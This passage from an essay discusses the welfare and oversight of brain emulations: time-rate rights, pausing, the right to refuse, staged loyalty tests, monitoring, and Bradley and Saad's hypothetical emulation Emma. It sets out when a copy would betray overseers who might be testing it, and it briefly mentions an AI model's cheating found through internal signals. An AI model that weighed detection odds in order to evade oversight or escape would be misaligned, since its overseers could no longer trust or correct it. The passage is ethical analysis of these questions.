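The experience of polar crews and the Mars volunteers suggests that company, a purpose and an end date help people cope. An emulation would also need a virtual body and somewhere to use it. Hanson imagined fast emulations living among small, familiar-looking trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day for those running at about 260 times human speed. In a talk reported by io9, Sandberg raised the possibility that simple virtual worlds would be too boring and need improving. According to the publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014), his paper that year on the ethics of emulation treats emulations' quality of life as an open problem, and he sees a pressing need for people who build brain models to guard against software suffering.

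The talk also raised the idea of "time-rate rights", a right to run in real time so that an emulation can take part in ordinary society. At human speed, it could phone its sister, and if an overseer took five minutes to answer an alarm, the emulation would experience only a five-minute wait. But a rule requiring human speed might make an emulation miserable if it cut the emulation off from friends running 1,000 times faster.

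Limiting speed would give emulations better contact with people outside, which might lower their risk of breakdown, and would give overseers more time to respond. It would not by itself reduce the number of breakdowns for a given amount of work. If each subjective year carries a 1% risk, a hundred copies running at 10 times human speed would have about as many breakdowns as one copy running at 1,000 times, roughly 0.8 per clock month in either case.

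Giving emulations regular rest without deceiving them would take much more computing power. One that worked 40 of the 168 hours in a week would need about four times as much per hour of work as one that never stopped. Shulman proposes saving an emulation at its best moment and starting each task from that saved state. This would avoid the extra computing and reduce tiredness, because each copy would start with a rested brain. But each copy might remember returning from the same holiday as 10,000 copies before it. If it found out, it would probably feel cheated, even though it was rested.

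### Pausing and long-term patients

Pausing an emulation is kinder than deleting it only if someone eventually restarts it. Sandberg distinguished ordinary death, which irreversibly stops a person's experience, from "partial deaths", in which an emulation loses only the memories since its last backup. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, an article about his paper, asks whether emulations could demand a right to run from time to time. That might take little computing power. Giving each of a million paused copies one subjective day per calendar year would take about as much as running 2,740 emulations at human speed, or fewer than three at 1,000 times human speed. But a copy that woke for one day each year would experience only a couple of months while its friends outside grew old.

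Sandberg's paper also discusses emulations that fall ill and don't recover. He argued that if it would be wrong to end the life of a person in the same condition, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. He thought this might leave society with many emulation "patients" who needed significant resources and had no realistic chance of a cure. Some could be early emulations with brain damage from a flawed scan, and he told Live Science that we would have a duty to look after them.

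Running the permanent patients might take less computing power than he feared, at least if the healthy emulations run fast. Suppose an operator keeps 1,000 copies working at 1,000 times human speed, 560 of them break down each clock month, and one in ten of those never recovers. After ten years there would be about 6,700 permanent patients. If computing power is proportional to speed, running all the patients at human speed would take as much of it as about seven workers, or 0.7% of the workforce. At that speed they could also talk to human doctors. But there would have to be enough doctors for 6,700 patients, who would fill several large psychiatric hospitals.

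The operator could instead pause the patients until someone found a treatment. This would end any felt distress at once without destroying anyone, which doctors can't do for dying patients. io9 reports that Sandberg wondered whether to "store it indefinitely" when an emulation's life is not worth experiencing or it can't express its wishes. But an operator could easily say "storage" and mean deletion, and would have a strong incentive to classify troublesome copies as incurable.

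### The right to say no

A right to refuse work would let an emulation end a bad situation before it broke down, and each refusal would give its overseers an honest sign of strain. But copying makes this right easy to get around. If an emulation would turn down an unpleasant job nine times in ten, an operator who kept resetting it and asking again in slightly different words would have a 90% chance of getting a yes within 22 attempts. The copy that said yes would not know about the refusals. For the right to be effective, someone other than the operator would have to count the answers of every copy started from the same saved state.

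Hanson thought the best way to keep peace with emulations would be to let them live, work, lend and trade among ordinary people. Revolts are rare between groups that mix. Short people could plausibly band together and kill all the tall people, for example, but some of their best friends are tall, and they would wonder which group might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He warned especially against banishing emulations or treating them as property. An emulation that could leave for another employer would have less reason to betray its current one.

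Conditions like these would lower distress itself, because they change what an emulation goes through. They would also mostly keep working if an emulation found out about them. A copy that learned its overseers had spent money on its comfort would have no grievance, unless its companions had been informing on it.

The weakness of care is that it costs money. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses a proposal to make up for harm to an AI by giving it large amounts of pleasure, and compares this to free-range farming, in which a cow has a happy life before it is slaughtered. Most shoppers buy cheaper meat, and most customers would probably choose an emulation that cost a quarter as much as a rested one.

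A company might reply that it had to cut corners or lose the market to rivals who treated emulations worse. Bradley and Saad point out that this excuse is self-fulfilling, because the race exists only if companies act on it. They tentatively suggest a tax on mistreatment, calculated by multiplying how strongly a system shows signs of having moral interests by how badly its operator treats it. Operators would owe nothing for a well-treated emulation, or for a spreadsheet, which shows no such signs. The tax would narrow the price gap, though only in countries that adopted it, and inspectors would need a measure of mistreatment that operators couldn't fake.

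### Testing copies in staged situations

Shulman's loyalty tests rely on copying. All copies started from one saved state begin with the same motives, so overseers could put some through staged situations and give the real work to fresh copies. They would replace each working copy after a short time, before its values could drift. A bank can't test a human cashier this way, because it can't offer the cashier 1,000 different bribes and erase the memory of each before trying the next.

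He also described teams of monitors for enforcing treaties between powers that distrust each other. Each team would contain copies from every side, and any member could raise the alarm. Members could send only short, public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them. Overseers could watch a workforce of emulations in a similar way, with monitors from several donors so that one weakness would not disable all of them.

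Overseers learn something from a staged situation only if the emulation thinks it might be real. Let q be the probability the emulation gives to that, G what it would gain by betraying its overseers in a real situation, and C what it would lose by doing so in a test. If it cares only about itself, it will betray them when qG > (1 − q)C, or q > C/(G + C). If G is nine times C, that threshold is 10%. Overseers who staged 99 false opportunities for every real one would push q down to about 1%, so even a disloyal copy would behave.

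This would deter betrayal without making the copies loyal. It would work worst on copies that expect deletion or are desperate to escape, because a small C or a large G pushes the threshold towards zero.

The tests would also lead the emulation to doubt everything else. If 99 in 100 opportunities to escape are fake, then an overseer's kind words, a new friend, or a promise that asking for help is safe might be fake too. Overseers need the emulation to believe that promise if they want honest reports of distress.

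Employers have already learned that some deceptions damage trust more than others. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks on them, and most people put up with it. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy sent one that promised a Christmas bonus of $650. About 500 employees fell for it and learned they would get extra security training instead. The company apologised after the story reached the press.

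Airline pilots tolerate much more alarming tests, including engine fires and failed landing gear, because they know they are in a simulator and that the exercise is for everyone's safety. Overseers couldn't be quite so open, since an emulation that recognised every test would behave well only during tests. But they could tell the donor before the scan that some situations would be staged, and promise never to fake certain things, such as a death in the family or an offer of help. The emulation would remember agreeing to this, so it would know what its overseers had promised not to fake, though it still wouldn't know which opportunities were real.

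### Looking inside

Overseers could avoid much of this deception by observing the emulation directly. They could monitor its simulated stress hormones and compare activity in the brain areas that produce fear with recordings made from the donor. Hanson expected emulations to have more conscious control over their faces than people do, and so to show fewer unintended signs of lying, which would make some such method necessary.

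Physical measurements have a mixed record of detecting deception in people. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraph examinations in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to the Soviet Union. A polygraph records little more than breathing, sweating and blood pressure. Overseers of an emulation could see far more, but they would have difficulty interpreting it. Anthropic's researchers could connect their model's cheating, which sounded calm, with desperation only because they already knew which internal pattern to look for.

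Monitoring lowers distress only if somebody acts on the results, and the wrong response can make the readings useless. Deleting every copy with a high fear reading would hide distress, much as deleting the copies that complain would. Altering a copy until its readings looked normal would also hide it.

Emulations might accept open monitoring more readily if they could also check on their overseers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that openness would make emulation technology safer if operators can keep the computers secure, but might make it more dangerous if the computers are deeply insecure. If outsiders could inspect the software responsible, an emulation would have more reason to believe that its operator honoured refusals or woke paused copies on time.

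### The case of Emma

Bradley and Saad imagine what selection, care and monitoring might become at a company under commercial pressure. In their story, AI systems cause a string of disasters in the late 2030s, and governments ban any more advanced than the best system of 2030. By 2080 a company called OpenMind sees brain emulation as a way around the ban. It has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys, and now wants a human emulation that can solve humanity's most pressing problems and handle paperwork. Employees who worry that emulations could be conscious tend to leave quietly.

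Engineers build that emulation, Emma, from averaged brain scans and adjust her until she can think coherently. OpenMind then tests her safety by repeatedly tricking her into believing that she has escaped and giving her apparent chances to copy herself, rewrite her goals or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, engineers erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They also erase her memory regularly when she behaves, so that she has no time to form a plan.

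They study her productivity just as carefully. Emma does bureaucratic work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation, so they often start her in that state. They roll her back instead of letting her sleep, and they restart her before she has lived a hundred subjective years, because her performance declines after that. For research, they develop a way for her to hand parts of a problem to copies that exist just long enough to report an answer.

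OpenMind controls her goals with a largely automated process that makes her feel stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has a disloyal thought, until she stops having such thoughts. She comes to hold her new values deeply, and they feel like her own. OpenMind then exposes her to exclusion, betrayal and bereavement. At first these experiences make her disloyal, so engineers adjust her until they mostly don't. The engineers also make her averse to examining her values.

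This stage takes about 10 million subjective years but just under two clock years. A single copy living through all of it would experience about two months every second. OpenMind then lets customers use her through a closely monitored interface, while it tests groups of copies in sealed virtual worlds for another 10 billion subjective years. It gives them chances to collude, overthrow humanity or report one another. Finally, it releases her, with a huge backlog of orders to fill and special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

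| What OpenMind does | Effect on her distress | What she might think if she found out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erases her memory after a test | Removes the memory, but only after she has lived through the test | Her own past is no guide to how they treat her |
| Starts her just after a vacation | Makes her feel rested | The vacation was a tool for getting more work out of her |
| Links disloyal thoughts to fear | Adds fear during training and perhaps less later | Her loyalty belongs to them |
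| Stages bereavements and betrayals | Adds grief | Any friend or any loss might be fake |
| Trains her to stay loyal when she is suffering | Leaves the suffering in place and removes one of its effects | Nobody has any reason to help her |

That last method is the most important for safety. OpenMind finds that distress damages Emma's conduct, as the argument from distress predicts, and responds by breaking that link. If this worked perfectly, Emma could be in despair without endangering anyone, and the company would lose its most selfish reason to care about her despair.

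### How far the story generalises

Bradley and Saad use Emma to show how many wrongs a company could easily commit, not to predict what will happen. They list ten, including destroying, deceiving, brainwashing, confining and exploiting her. They then consider ways to treat her better and find problems with most of them.

OpenMind might promise to monitor Emma's brain and keep her out of any state that indicates suffering in people. But they argue that much of her training would put her in states unlike any that neuroscientists have studied in people, so nobody could be sure what she felt. She might even suffer in ways that humans can't experience or imagine. This objection depends heavily on how OpenMind made her. An emulation of one healthy donor would start out coherent, in brain states much like those that doctors already know, and would not need millions of years of adjustment. It would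 enter unfamiliar states only as its overseers edited it, which is a good reason to edit it as little as possible.

Bradley and Saad also argue that OpenMind has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering but not suffering itself, since customers would object to an assistant that wept but not to one that was secretly miserable. This applies to emulations of any kind. A company that took the argument from distress seriously would have some reason to look for hidden misery, because it could end in betrayal. But training Emma to stay loyal while she suffers would remove that reason, and might well cost less than making her happy. They consider having a welfare officer within the company to defend her interests. They think this may be necessary but is far from enough, since OpenMind can't guarantee her representation in the wider society where customers put her to work.

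OpenMind could respond to the charge that it destroys people by saving backups of Emma at key moments. Bradley and Saad reply that this would at best reduce wrongful destruction by multiplying wrongful creation, and that nothing would ensure the backups weren't deleted too. The objection about creation seems stronger for running copies than for files, because a file that never runs has no experiences, so it is hard to see how saving it brings anyone into a bad life. But such a file doesn't give the deleted copy any more life, and once somebody runs it, there is another Emma who needs computing power, company and perhaps treatment.

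OpenMind can't just ask for her consent either. It would have to shape her before she was capable of consenting, and it deceives her too thoroughly for her agreement to be informed. The donor of an ordinary emulation could agree to the tests, the monitoring and the terms of work before the scan, when no company had yet had a chance to alter their mind. But the first donor would be agreeing to conditions that nobody had lived in. Once the emulation had lived in them, its operators could reset it to a state in which it still thought the conditions sounded reasonable.
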